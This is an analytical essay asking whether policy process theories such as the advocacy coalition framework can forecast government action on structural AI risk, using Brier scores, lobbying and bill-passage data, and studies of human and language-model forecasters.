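# Can policy process theories predict anything useful about action on structural AI risk?

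## What are policy process theories, and what is structural AI risk?

Policy process theories are general accounts of how public policies arise, persist and change. Political scientists have built them mostly from past cases, such as air pollution rules, nuclear power and smoking bans. Structural AI risk, a newer idea, is the risk of harm from how artificial intelligence changes incentives, institutions and dependence across society, even when no single accident or misuse causes it. People who want to reduce this risk need governments and other institutions to behave differently, and would like to know beforehand which ones are likely to do so.

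### What the theories are for

Policy scholars distinguish knowledge *in* the policy process from knowledge *of* it, and Nowlin (2011) uses this distinction to define the field in *Theories of the Policy Process*. An economist who estimates how much a cigarette tax would reduce smoking contributes knowledge in the process. Policy process theories concern knowledge of the process, such as why one state has the tax and its neighbour does not.

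Textbooks long described policymaking as a sequence of stages: a problem reaches the agenda, officials draft a response, a legislature adopts it, agencies carry it out and somebody evaluates the result. The political scientist Paul Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, argued that this picture had outlived its usefulness, largely because it is not a causal theory. It gives the order of events but doesn't explain why one problem moves on to the next stage and another stalls. Sabatier also pointed out that disputes over American air pollution policy in the 1980s concerned matters like whether the ozone standard should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million. Influencing such a decision took technical knowledge, a sense of when and where to intervene, and the willingness to keep at it for years. Specialists had all three, but the general public and most legislators lacked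 the technical knowledge.

Policy process researchers distinguish between frameworks, theories and models, and the difference matters for prediction. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) defines all three. A framework identifies and sorts the factors that seem relevant to a phenomenon. A theory makes general causal claims about some of those factors. A model states exact relationships among a few variables under defined conditions.

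A fishery shows how frameworks, theories and models fit together. The framework is a checklist of who fishes, under what rules, and with what knowledge of the stock. A theory might be that fishers who act independently will take too much. A model fixes the assumptions, for instance that anyone may enter, nobody limits the catch, and the gain from each further fish first rises and then falls. These assumptions imply that the fishers will race to use up the stock. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics, reports in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2011) that field and laboratory research strongly support this prediction where users cannot communicate or change the rules together. She reserved precise prediction for models. Several models can fit one theory, and several theories can fit one framework, so a model's failure need not count against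 the framework. A framework alone is hard to refute because a checklist contains no claim about what will happen.

### The basic terms, in a quarrel about smoking

Suppose a city must decide whether to allow smoking in restaurants. The *policy subsystem* is the set of people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. Here it would include council members, the health department, restaurant owners, tobacco companies, doctors' associations, a few university researchers and the local health reporter. Researchers have to judge where a subsystem's boundary lies. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, describe how researchers decided that car pollution in the United States formed a separate subsystem from air pollution in general, because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, large dedicated units in the federal and Californian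 agencies, different industry lobbies and a distinct research community.

An *advocacy coalition* consists of actors in the subsystem who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate their efforts over time. Doctors, health officials and a sympathetic council member who plan their testimony together are a coalition, whereas a restaurant owner and a tobacco company that both dislike the ban but never work together are not. Coalition members have to agree on the *policy core*, which is the basic goals and approach of a policy. Whether the city may restrict smoking on private premises at all is part of the core, while the size of the fine is a technical detail.

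A *venue* is an institution with authority to decide on the issue. Restaurant owners who lose in the council may try a court, or ask the state legislature to overrule the city. Suppose the council spends fifteen years enlarging the no-smoking section by a few tables at a time, then bans smoking in every workplace in a single vote. That vote is a *punctuation*, a policy change much larger than the usual changes in the same area. If a neighboring city copies the ban because the first city's restaurants seem to have kept their customers, that is *policy diffusion*, in which one government's choice affects the choices of others.

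### Three approaches and their puzzles

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. They wanted to understand long fights among experts over "wicked" problems, in which goals conflict, technical facts are in dispute and actors from several levels of government take part, and to learn what difference scientific information makes. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) add that the two were also dissatisfied with the stages account and with existing studies of how agencies carry out policy. Early applications concerned American energy and the environment, the founders' own subjects, but the framework later spread to other researchers and subjects. Of 54 further case studies that Sabatier and Weible counted after 1999, only five came from the founders or their students, and 28 dealt with economic or social issues such as taxation, drugs or domestic violence.

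Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced punctuated equilibrium theory in 1991 and set it out at length in a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They had noticed that the same American institutions leave most policies nearly unchanged for years but occasionally overturn one. Existing theories could explain either the stability or the upheaval, and Baumgartner and Jones wanted one theory that explained both. Their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), opens with examples of change. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be too cheap to meter, but two decades later they thought the technology dangerous. Smoking went from glamorous to dirty in about thirty years. Federal involvement in crime policy was modest until the late 1960s, but Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues report in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006) that federal spending on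 crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

Diffusion research started from the observation that governments deciding separately often pass similar laws. They may face the same problem at the same time, or they may be watching each other, and it is hard to tell which from a list of adoption dates. Nowlin traces the work in political science back to Jack Walker in 1969, and credits Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry, from 1990 on, with making diffusion a way to understand the policy process as a whole. In one study that Nowlin reviews, American cities were more likely to restrict smoking if the nearest big city had already done so. Of the three approaches, diffusion is closest to modelling, because researchers can count adoptions by date and place.

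All three are still current, and each has a chapter in the fifth edition of *Theories of the Policy Process*, the field's standard handbook.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People usually classify the dangers of AI by the last step before the harm. It counts as an accident when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone, and as misuse when a criminal fakes a voice to empty a bank account. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this classification leaves out a great deal, because technology also creates danger by changing the situation in which people act. Their historical example is the European railway before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though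 the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural to the extent that changing any one actor's behaviour would leave it about the same. Under the accident or misuse view, one can point to an engineer or a criminal who could have reduced the risk by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

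AI can alter the structure. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missile submarines, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case counts as both an accident and a structural failure, so the categories are more useful as questions to ask about any harm than as mutually exclusive classes.

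### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version of the structural argument so far. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

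If AI becomes the cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, people will be needed less and will lose some of the influence that being needed gives them, which is so constant that hardly anyone notices it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable. One social system, such as the state, can't be counted on to correct problems in another, such as the economy. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the profit on lobbying, and people who live on state support after losing their wages depend on a government that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen without any AI system rebelling, and the economy may look healthy throughout. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence,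 limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate, strengthening human control over institutions, and researching how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. They also state that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Later definitions keep the general idea but differ in ways that matter for politics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until a critical event triggers catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' account does not require such an event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes whether people keep practical options for contesting or replacing the systems they have come to depend on. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes research on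 structural risk as the study of feedback loops, inequalities of power, and the points where governance could influence them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sharpest recent criticism, a sociological one: gradual scenarios treat technology as the cause of change and society as passive. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and hardly anybody fights back, although people have often resisted new technologies. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one system weakens resistance in the others. But their argument is about incentives, and it doesn't cover the subjects of policy process theories, such as how opposition forms, which institutions take it up and when it wins.

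### The choice at stake

A small foundation that worries about structural AI risk might have enough money to pay two people for three years. They could brief members of a legislative committee, press a competition regulator to look at the firms that supply AI, support a lawsuit, send an engineer to a standards body, or back a bill in one American state and hope that others copy it. They cannot do all of these well, and influence in a specialised field takes years to build, so a wrong choice may use up the whole grant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name legislatures, agencies and courts as the places where countries usually change structural pressures at home, and they identify regulators' lack of resources and competence as the biggest obstacle. Internationally, there is no overarching authority. This rules out few of the foundation's options. The risk also involves employment, taxation, defence and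 competition policy, each with its own specialists, and the foundation has no obvious way to tell which of them it should get to know.

A theory that could predict which coalition will gain ground, which venue will open or which state others will follow would be very useful here. A long-standing complaint is that these theories explain policy change well after it has happened but forecast it poorly, and the theorists' own statements give this some support. Sabatier and Weible call a shock from outside the subsystem necessary but not sufficient for major change, then add two other routes to it. According to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, a punctuation may follow a single major event or a slow build-up of minor ones. A historian looking back at a major reform will nearly always find one or the other. The foundation has to commit its money while the shocks and build-ups are still going on,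 and most of them will not lead to major change.

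## What would count as a useful prediction of policy change?

*On prediction in political science* (Dowding and Miller, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "prediction" that people tend to confuse when they complain that policy theories predict poorly. Pragmatic prediction means forecasting events, such as whether Congress will pass a given bill this year. Scientific prediction means drawing a testable implication from a theory, and the data that test it may be decades old. Suppose a theory holds that cities copy their neighbours' smoking bans. It implies that cities next to one with a ban adopted their own sooner than otherwise similar cities did. A researcher can check this in old records without knowing which city will act next.

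Dowding (2020), in *Why Forecast?*, compares political science with astronomy. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse but not a meteorite landing on the White House lawn, and this limit doesn't discredit astronomy. Political scientists can likewise forecast only where patterns are fairly stable and the data are good, as they sometimes are for elections. A policy theory could therefore be true without helping anyone forecast what will happen to next year's bills.

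### Forecasting, history and explanation

Dowding and Miller hold that the main aim of political science is explanation, which requires scientific prediction. They warn that a good forecast will not always help anyone change the outcome. A rise in the number of lobbyists working on a bill might reliably signal that a vote is near, but hiring more lobbyists would not make the vote happen sooner.

Northcott (2023), in *Prediction, history, and political science*, accepts the distinction but has less faith in tests on past data. After a candidate wins an election, many explanations look plausible, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Few of the many pundits who can explain five election results in a row could have predicted all five. Forecasters who commit to a prediction in advance can't adjust their theory to fit what happened.

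Politics is hard to forecast. Outside a laboratory, many causes vary at once, so researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one. Causal relations also tend to hold in one setting and fail in another. One study found that a higher minimum wage raised employment in one setting, but economists do not expect the same result where the minimum is already high or the increase is large. Northcott therefore wants political scientists to do more contextual history, which means studying a single case closely and looking for further evidence to distinguish between rival explanations. After an election, for example, they might interview voters or compare districts.

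Northcott's example is Donatella della Porta's work on political violence in Italy and Germany in the 1960s and 1970s. Della Porta found that arrests weakened loosely organised groups the most. The groups that survived were centralised and closed, recruited less, and increasingly chose their targets for internal reasons such as discipline. Della Porta limited this explanation to left-wing, class-based groups in democracies. Researchers doing such work can still use whatever parts of general theories suit the case.

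But advice about what to do next requires prediction, and Northcott allows two grounds for confidence in such advice. An adviser may have a record of successful forecasts in a setting that has stayed much the same, or may know the local situation well enough to be sure of not having missed an important cause. On this view, someone who has followed one legislative committee for ten years may have better grounds for forecasting what it will do than a theorist of legislatures.

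Hay (2017), in *Explanation, prediction, causation*, objects to making prediction central. He was responding to an earlier book by Dowding, which he read as counting a theory as explanatory if it yields an expectation that the evidence can bear out. For Hay, an explanation must describe causes that could really have produced the outcome, and its author must believe it. A model that assumes perfectly selfish politicians may give the right answer, but it explains nothing if its builder knows the assumption is false. Hay agrees that people study politics partly to improve it, but he argues that they can look ahead for that purpose while admitting that they cannot predict.

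This is a good argument against judging explanations by forecasts alone, but it is less helpful to the small foundation with one grant to spend. Anyone who advises the foundation to approach the competition regulator rather than the legislature is claiming that the money is more likely to achieve something there, and that claim may be wrong. A credible causal story isn't enough to choose between them, because someone can usually tell one about the legislature too.

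### Four things a theory could offer

A policy theory might give the foundation a forecast of one event with a date attached, a ranking of its options, a conditional claim, or a claim about the overall pattern of change.

A dated forecast consists of a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. An example is a 20 per cent chance that a state legislature will pass a bill on AI audits by next June. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) follows a mining dispute that shows why the deadline matters. In 1997 the American Interior Department's chief lawyer ruled that an old statute allowed only one ore-processing site per mining claim. The industry asked Congress to overturn the ruling, and by the end of 1999 it had won an exemption for a single mine. A forecast that the industry would lose would have looked right at that point, but wrong after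 2001, when a new administration withdrew the restriction.

Forecasts like this are mostly useful for ruling bills out. If a bill is almost certain to pass, the foundation doesn't need to spend money on it, and if it is almost certain to fail, only very large stakes would justify the expense. For bills in between, the forecast gives the odds of passage but not how much two more people would change them.

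A ranking fits the foundation's problem better, because choosing between venues does not require exact odds. A theory that could reliably rank one state legislature above another, and both above Congress, would be useful even if all its probabilities were too high. The foundation would still have to consider what each venue could do about structural risk, since the measure most likely to pass may also be the least important.

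A conditional claim has the form "if X, then Y is more likely", for instance that a bill to limit automated hiring does better once a large union supports it. The foundation could act on this claim by recruiting the union, or by holding back its money until the union supports the bill. Conditional claims are the closest of the four to scientific prediction, but they are hard to check in a single case because nobody sees what would have happened without X. Even with many cases, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that unions support bills that are already doing well.

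A claim about the overall pattern, such as that most policies hardly change for years while a few change a great deal, gives the foundation no reason to choose one actor or venue over another. It could still affect the budget. For example, the foundation might pay one person for six years instead of two people for three. Punctuated equilibrium theory mainly offers claims about patterns, and Jones and Baumgartner decline to forecast single events. Diffusion researchers, notably Connor and Clauset, have come closer to making forecasts that can be scored.

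### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose a legislature considers ten AI proposals and passes one. A forecaster who gave every proposal a 50 per cent chance is off by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25, the average of the squared errors. A forecaster who gave every proposal 10 per cent is off by 0.9 on the one that passed and by 0.1 on the other nine, and scores (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. A forecaster who gave 40 per cent to the proposal that passed and 7 per cent to each of the others scores about 0.04.

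Improving the score from 0.25 to 0.09 required only the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the outcome occurred. Improving it from 0.09 to 0.04 required telling the proposals apart. A theory could help with that, but it could also make the forecast worse. If the forecaster had put the 40 per cent on a proposal that failed and 7 per cent on the one that succeeded, the score would have been about 0.11, worse than the 0.09 from using the base rate alone.

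A forecaster can also score well and be of no use to the foundation. Giving each of the ten proposals a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one passed, but it offers no reason to back one over another. To choose a venue, the foundation needs forecasts that distinguish likelier from less likely events. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, separate this ability from calibration using a standard formula, in which the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts distinguish events in this way, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with.

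### How often policy changes anyway

The simplest alternative to any theory is to assume that nothing will change. Baumgartner and colleagues measured how often that assumption is correct in Washington. Between 1999 and 2002 they picked lobbyists at random, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked each lobbyist about the last issue they had dealt with. They then followed the 98 issues the lobbyists named for about four years. The sample is valuable because it includes proposals that were never adopted, which researchers miss if they start with laws that passed.

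After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 17. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. A forecast of "no change" would therefore have been right for 69 per cent of issues over two years and 59 per cent over four. A forecaster who knew the two-year rate and gave every issue a 31 per cent chance of change would have had a Brier score of about 0.21. Of the 68 issues on which policy had not changed after two years, ten saw change in the next two, all of it significant.

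Most of the obvious predictors helped very little. The correlation between a side's total resources and its success was only 0.08, partly because well-funded campaigns tended to face well-funded opponents. Media and government attention also predicted little, and partisan issues changed about as often as others. A large resource advantage over the other side mattered somewhat. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the chance of change within two years from 17 to 32 per cent, but the effect was not significant after four years. A foundation with two staff could hardly shift that balance by itself, but it could join a side that already has the advantage.

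The White House was the exception. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, the status quo had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29 per cent if it was. When the administration defended the status quo, the chance of change fell from 24 per cent to 6 per cent.

This conditional claim could affect which actor an advocate approaches, but it has weaknesses. The administration actively opposed the status quo on only 12 issues and defended it on 18. The researchers fitted the model to the same issues it describes, so it has not been tested on new ones. Presidents may also prefer fights they expect to win, in which case persuading the White House to take up a cause that is unlikely to succeed would achieve less than these percentages suggest. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves call it "a fool's errand" to search for single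 factors that predict policy change.

### Models of which bills pass

A bill is a much narrower target than an issue and much less likely to succeed. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, counted 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513, or just under 4 per cent, became law. A forecaster who always answers "no" would be right about 96 per cent of the time but miss every law, so Nay scored probabilities rather than the share of right answers.

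Nay trained statistical models on earlier Congresses, used them to forecast which bills the next one would enact, and repeated this for seven Congresses. Some models used context, such as the sponsor's party and committee posts and the number of co-sponsors. Others used the wording of the bill. For comparison, Nay used the share of the same chamber's bills that were enacted in earlier Congresses. The Brier scores were as follows.

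| Information used | Bill as introduced | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

These scores look far better than the 0.21 for the lobbying issues, but only because bills fail so often. A Brier score means little without a comparison to the base rate for the same questions.

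On bills as introduced, the best model improved on the base rate by about a sixth. It was better at ranking bills. Given one that passed and one that failed, it ranked the one that passed higher about 85 per cent of the time. This rose to 96 per cent with the latest versions of the bills, but some of the gain probably reflects progress the bills had already made. The text of 87 per cent of bills never changes after introduction, because those bills never advance, so a revised text is a sign that a bill is advancing. A foundation planning three years of work has to rely on the earlier, weaker forecast.

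The subject of a bill can also change. The 906-page Affordable Care Act began as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed services. A forecast on the day it was introduced that it would pass would have been correct, but would not have helped anyone predict health policy.

*How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) applied a similar method to American state legislatures. It used a bill's text, sponsors, committees and other features to predict whether the bill would get floor action, which comes well before enactment.

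The base rate in Congress is even lower for AI bills. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, searched the official records of Congresses since 2015 and found 558 bills about AI, of which 14 (2.5 per cent) became law. They also had language models predict the outcomes of 99 AI bills from several governments. Of these bills, 38 had passed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.50.

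A prediction based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. A language model that read a summary of the bill scored 0.80. Adding a list of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89, and a set-up in which eight AI agents discussed each bill for three rounds reached 0.96. The last score is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because 64 per cent of the bills predated the models' training, and the training data may have included the results. The list of earlier events is also suspect, because when Le and colleagues checked such events for 50 policies, 229 of the events they kept came from analyses published after the date of the bill.

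The 0.86 may be the most useful number here because it amounts to a crude ranking of venues. In this sample, AI bills before Congress mostly failed and those elsewhere mostly passed, so a bill's venue was a better predictor of whether it passed than its text. The difference may be exaggerated, since 38 per cent of the sample passed, far above the usual rate in Congress, and the records of how bills entered the sample are incomplete. But a theory used to choose a state legislature over Congress still has to improve on this simple ranking, which leads to the same choice.

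### Forecasters and language models on AI policy

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and combine them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates ...* covered AI laws passed before 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to impose binding requirements on AI specifically, so executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not qualify. The final crowd forecast was 1 per cent, and no such law passed. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* on another platform, Metaculus. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The crowd put the probability at 99 per cent, and the question resolved as yes in July 2024.

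A 1 per cent forecast of something that doesn't happen has a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but RAND's figure is the last one before the question closed, when Congress had little time left to act. A foundation would have needed the forecast a year or two earlier. Few AI bills pass, so "no" was also very likely to be the right answer. Two well-chosen questions are too few to establish a track record, and there seems to be no overall accuracy score for Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023), a series of 70 questions about government policy.

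Experts in a subject do not necessarily forecast it better than good generalists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI or pandemics and others "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This is a weak reason for caution about Northcott's trust in local knowledge, because knowing about AI or viruses is different from knowing a particular committee and its members.

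Language models make larger tests possible. Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web access. On the questions that resolved after mid-2025, which they analyzed separately, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. On the politics questions, scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.220 across all six models, with at most 64 questions per model. Newer versions were not consistently better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current systems should easily beat these results, and a theory of policy change ought to beat them too.

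Other sets of questions have produced stronger results. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 model, and every model it tested did better on politics and governance than on economics and finance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The system's tests included 322 market questions on politics and policy, economics, and AI.

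*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, disputes claims that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters. Such claims usually rest on tests using questions that had already resolved, so information about the answers can leak into the systems' sources. On Metaculus' leaderboard, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots. The disagreement matters less to the foundation because it could consult people, machines or both for a small part of its budget. To be useful, a policy theory would have to add something to their forecasts.

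No one appears to have kept a scored record of forecasts about AI policy from the advocacy coalition framework or punctuated equilibrium theory. Making one would not be expensive. Before a legislative session opened, researchers could record the probability a theory implies for each bill, along with the base rate and a forecast from people or a language model, then compare the Brier scores when the session ended. In Congress, with a passage rate of 2.5 per cent, they would need about 400 AI bills to see ten become law. They would learn more quickly from state legislatures with higher passage rates, or from earlier stages such as committee votes.

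## Does the advocacy coalition framework say anything before the fact?

The advocacy coalition framework's main claims are stated as hypotheses, so anyone can work out what they imply about a policy before it changes. Two of them concern major change. The first is that major change requires a shock, learning or a negotiated agreement. This hypothesis rules out so little that it barely affects a forecast. The second is that a policy's core survives as long as the coalition that created it stays in power. It rules out much more, and would help the small foundation if it were true.

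### From beliefs to policy

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith saw politics as a contest between people trying to turn their beliefs into policy before their opponents do. Sabatier and Weible sort these beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality or how far to trust markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply these values to one subsystem and concern how serious its problems are, what causes them and whose welfare counts. They do not follow mechanically from the deep core. Some conservatives who generally prefer markets accept a good deal of water pollution regulation because they recognise that markets fail there. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as one programme's budget or the state of one district. They are the easiest to change because changing them requires less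 evidence and agreement among fewer people.

In the Lake Tahoe basin, for example, people have long disagreed about a policy core question, whether to develop the land or preserve it. The two sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

People interpret new information through their existing beliefs and remember defeats better than victories. As a result, they tend to overestimate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier and his colleagues called the "devil shift". This pushes allies together and makes compromise harder. Coalitions compete using six kinds of resources: legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. In most subsystems one coalition dominates, largely because more of its members hold positions of authority, and policy reflects that coalition's beliefs.

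In this account, learning from evidence may persuade a dominant coalition to adjust a standard, often over ten years or more, but hardly ever to give up its basic approach. The founders therefore concluded that major change had to start outside the subsystem. Sabatier and Weible give the example of the 1979 Iranian revolution, which affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Such a shock can attract attention, open or close venues, and shift resources to a rival coalition, which may then replace the dominant one and rewrite the policy core.

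In 2007 Sabatier and Weible added two more routes to policy change. The first is an internal shock, a disaster within the subsystem, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill for petroleum policy. It makes the dominant coalition doubt its own policies and encourages its critics. The second is a negotiated agreement, like the one that coalitions at Lake Tahoe reached in the 1980s after decades of fighting. Negotiation is most likely to start in a "hurting stalemate", when both sides find the status quo unacceptable and neither has a better venue to try.

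### The two hypotheses about major change

The first hypothesis was originally that the policy core of a government programme changes only if a significant shock has occurred outside the subsystem, and that such a shock may not be enough. Sabatier and Weible later added other routes to change, so Weible and Nohrstedt rewrote the hypothesis in *The advocacy coalition framework*. Their version, here called the routes hypothesis, is that a change in the policy core requires a significant external shock, a significant internal shock, policy-oriented learning, a negotiated agreement, "or some combination thereof", but that even all four together may not produce one.

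The second hypothesis, unchanged since the 1980s, is that the policy core of a programme in a given jurisdiction "will not be significantly revised" while the coalition that set it up remains in power there, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. We call this the incumbency hypothesis.

### What a necessary condition adds to a forecast

Imagine 1,000 five-year periods in different policy subsystems, 50 of which (5 per cent) contain a major change. Suppose that at least one of the listed conditions preceded each of the 50 changes, as the routes hypothesis requires, but that at least one was also present in 855 (90 per cent) of the 950 periods without a major change. Of the 905 periods in which a condition was present, 50 contain a major change, so observing a condition raises a forecaster's probability from 5 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. Over all 1,000 periods, using the hypothesis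 would improve the Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0472.

If every condition were absent, the forecaster would learn much more, because the probability would fall from 5 per cent to zero. But this happens in only 95 of the 1,000 periods, and the fall is only five percentage points.

The 90 per cent figure is invented but plausible. Sabatier and Weible count changes in economic conditions, public opinion and the governing coalition as external events, along with decisions in other subsystems. Few subsystems go five years without any of these. The word "significant" is supposed to exclude smaller events, but the hypothesis includes no threshold, and it is easier to call a recession significant once policy has changed.

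If a condition were present in only 10 per cent of the periods without major change, observing it would raise the probability to 34 per cent. A necessary condition is more useful to a forecaster the less often it occurs without major change following. Adding learning and negotiation to the list made the routes hypothesis harder to refute but also made the condition more common, and so less informative.

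Dowding (2018), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, similarly judges most of the framework's hypotheses close to trivial because nobody would believe their opposites. The opposite of the routes hypothesis, for example, would be that governments overturn established policies when nothing important has happened inside or outside the subsystem, nobody has learned anything and nobody has made a deal. Dowding also finds little empirical confirmation of the hypotheses, but values the detailed histories that researchers have written using the framework.

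### Why the incumbency hypothesis is easier to refute

In principle, a single case could refute either hypothesis. A major change with no shock, learning or agreement before it would refute the routes hypothesis, but a determined researcher can nearly always find some learning. The incumbency hypothesis allows only two exceptions, and both are fairly easy to observe.

Suppose doctors and health officials persuaded a city to ban smoking in restaurants, and their coalition still controls the council and the health department. No court or state legislature has intervened. The fines and exemptions may change, but the ban should survive. If the council replaces it with a voluntary code while the same coalition is in charge, the hypothesis is wrong.

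It also yields a forecast that could be written down beforehand. In the example of 1,000 periods, suppose that the founding coalition lost power, or a higher jurisdiction intervened, before all 50 major changes and in a fifth of the other periods. The forecast chance of major change would be about 21 per cent if either event had happened and zero if neither had. The Brier score would improve from 0.0475 to about 0.040, a much larger improvement than with the routes hypothesis. The foundation could use these forecasts to rank its options.

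The revisions worsened a problem with the incumbency hypothesis, though. If the founding coalition learns that its policy has failed and rewrites the core itself, the policy changes by a route the framework now includes, even though the founders never lost power. A dominant coalition that signs a negotiated agreement may also stay in power. Weible and Nohrstedt added learning and agreements to the routes hypothesis but left the incumbency hypothesis unchanged. They say it is still an open question when dominant coalitions defend the status quo and when they seek change.

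A defender could make the hypothesis true by definition by arguing that a coalition with new core beliefs is no longer the same coalition, or that one that has to negotiate is no longer really in power. Nobody could then use the hypothesis to forecast anything.

### What the reviews of applications found

Researchers have used the framework widely. Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009), in *Themes and Variations*, reviewed 80 applications from its first two decades. Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, covered another 161 from 2007 to 2014, by more than 130 first authors in 25 countries. Most of these concerned places outside the United States, and qualitative methods were the most common. But applying the framework does not necessarily test it, and Sabatier and Weible concede that some applications merely identify the two sides of a debate, which any experienced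 practitioner could do.

Of the 161 applications, 67 dealt with the theory of policy change. *Policy Change* (Pierce, Peterson and Hicks, 2020) examined these 67 articles, which describe 148 policy processes. According to Knowt's study notes on the paper, policy changed in 131 of the processes and stayed the same in 17.

| Recorded by researchers | Policy changed (131) | Policy unchanged (17) |
|---|---|---|
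| At least one route | 123 (94%) | 12 (71%) |
| External event | 78 (60%) | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 2 (12%) |
| Change imposed from above | 20 (15%) | 0 |
| Internal event | 13 (10%) | 1 (6%) |

The first row includes change imposed by a higher jurisdiction, which Pierce, Peterson and Hicks treat as a fifth route. Taken at face value, these shares mean that observing at least one route would raise a 5 per cent forecast to about 6.5 per cent. Observing an external event would raise it only to 5.1 per cent, because external events, which were originally central to the theory, were about as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed.

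Negotiated agreements look more useful, since they would raise the forecast to about 12 per cent, but the comparison rests on only two cases in which policy did not change. The whole sample is also badly skewed towards change, since policy stayed the same in only 17 of the 148 processes, compared with more than half of Baumgartner and colleagues' randomly chosen lobbying issues. Researchers who study a policy that did not change probably choose one where change seemed likely, so the unchanged cases may contain more shocks than usual. The evidence is too weak to show exactly how much the routes help, but it gives no sign that they help a lot.

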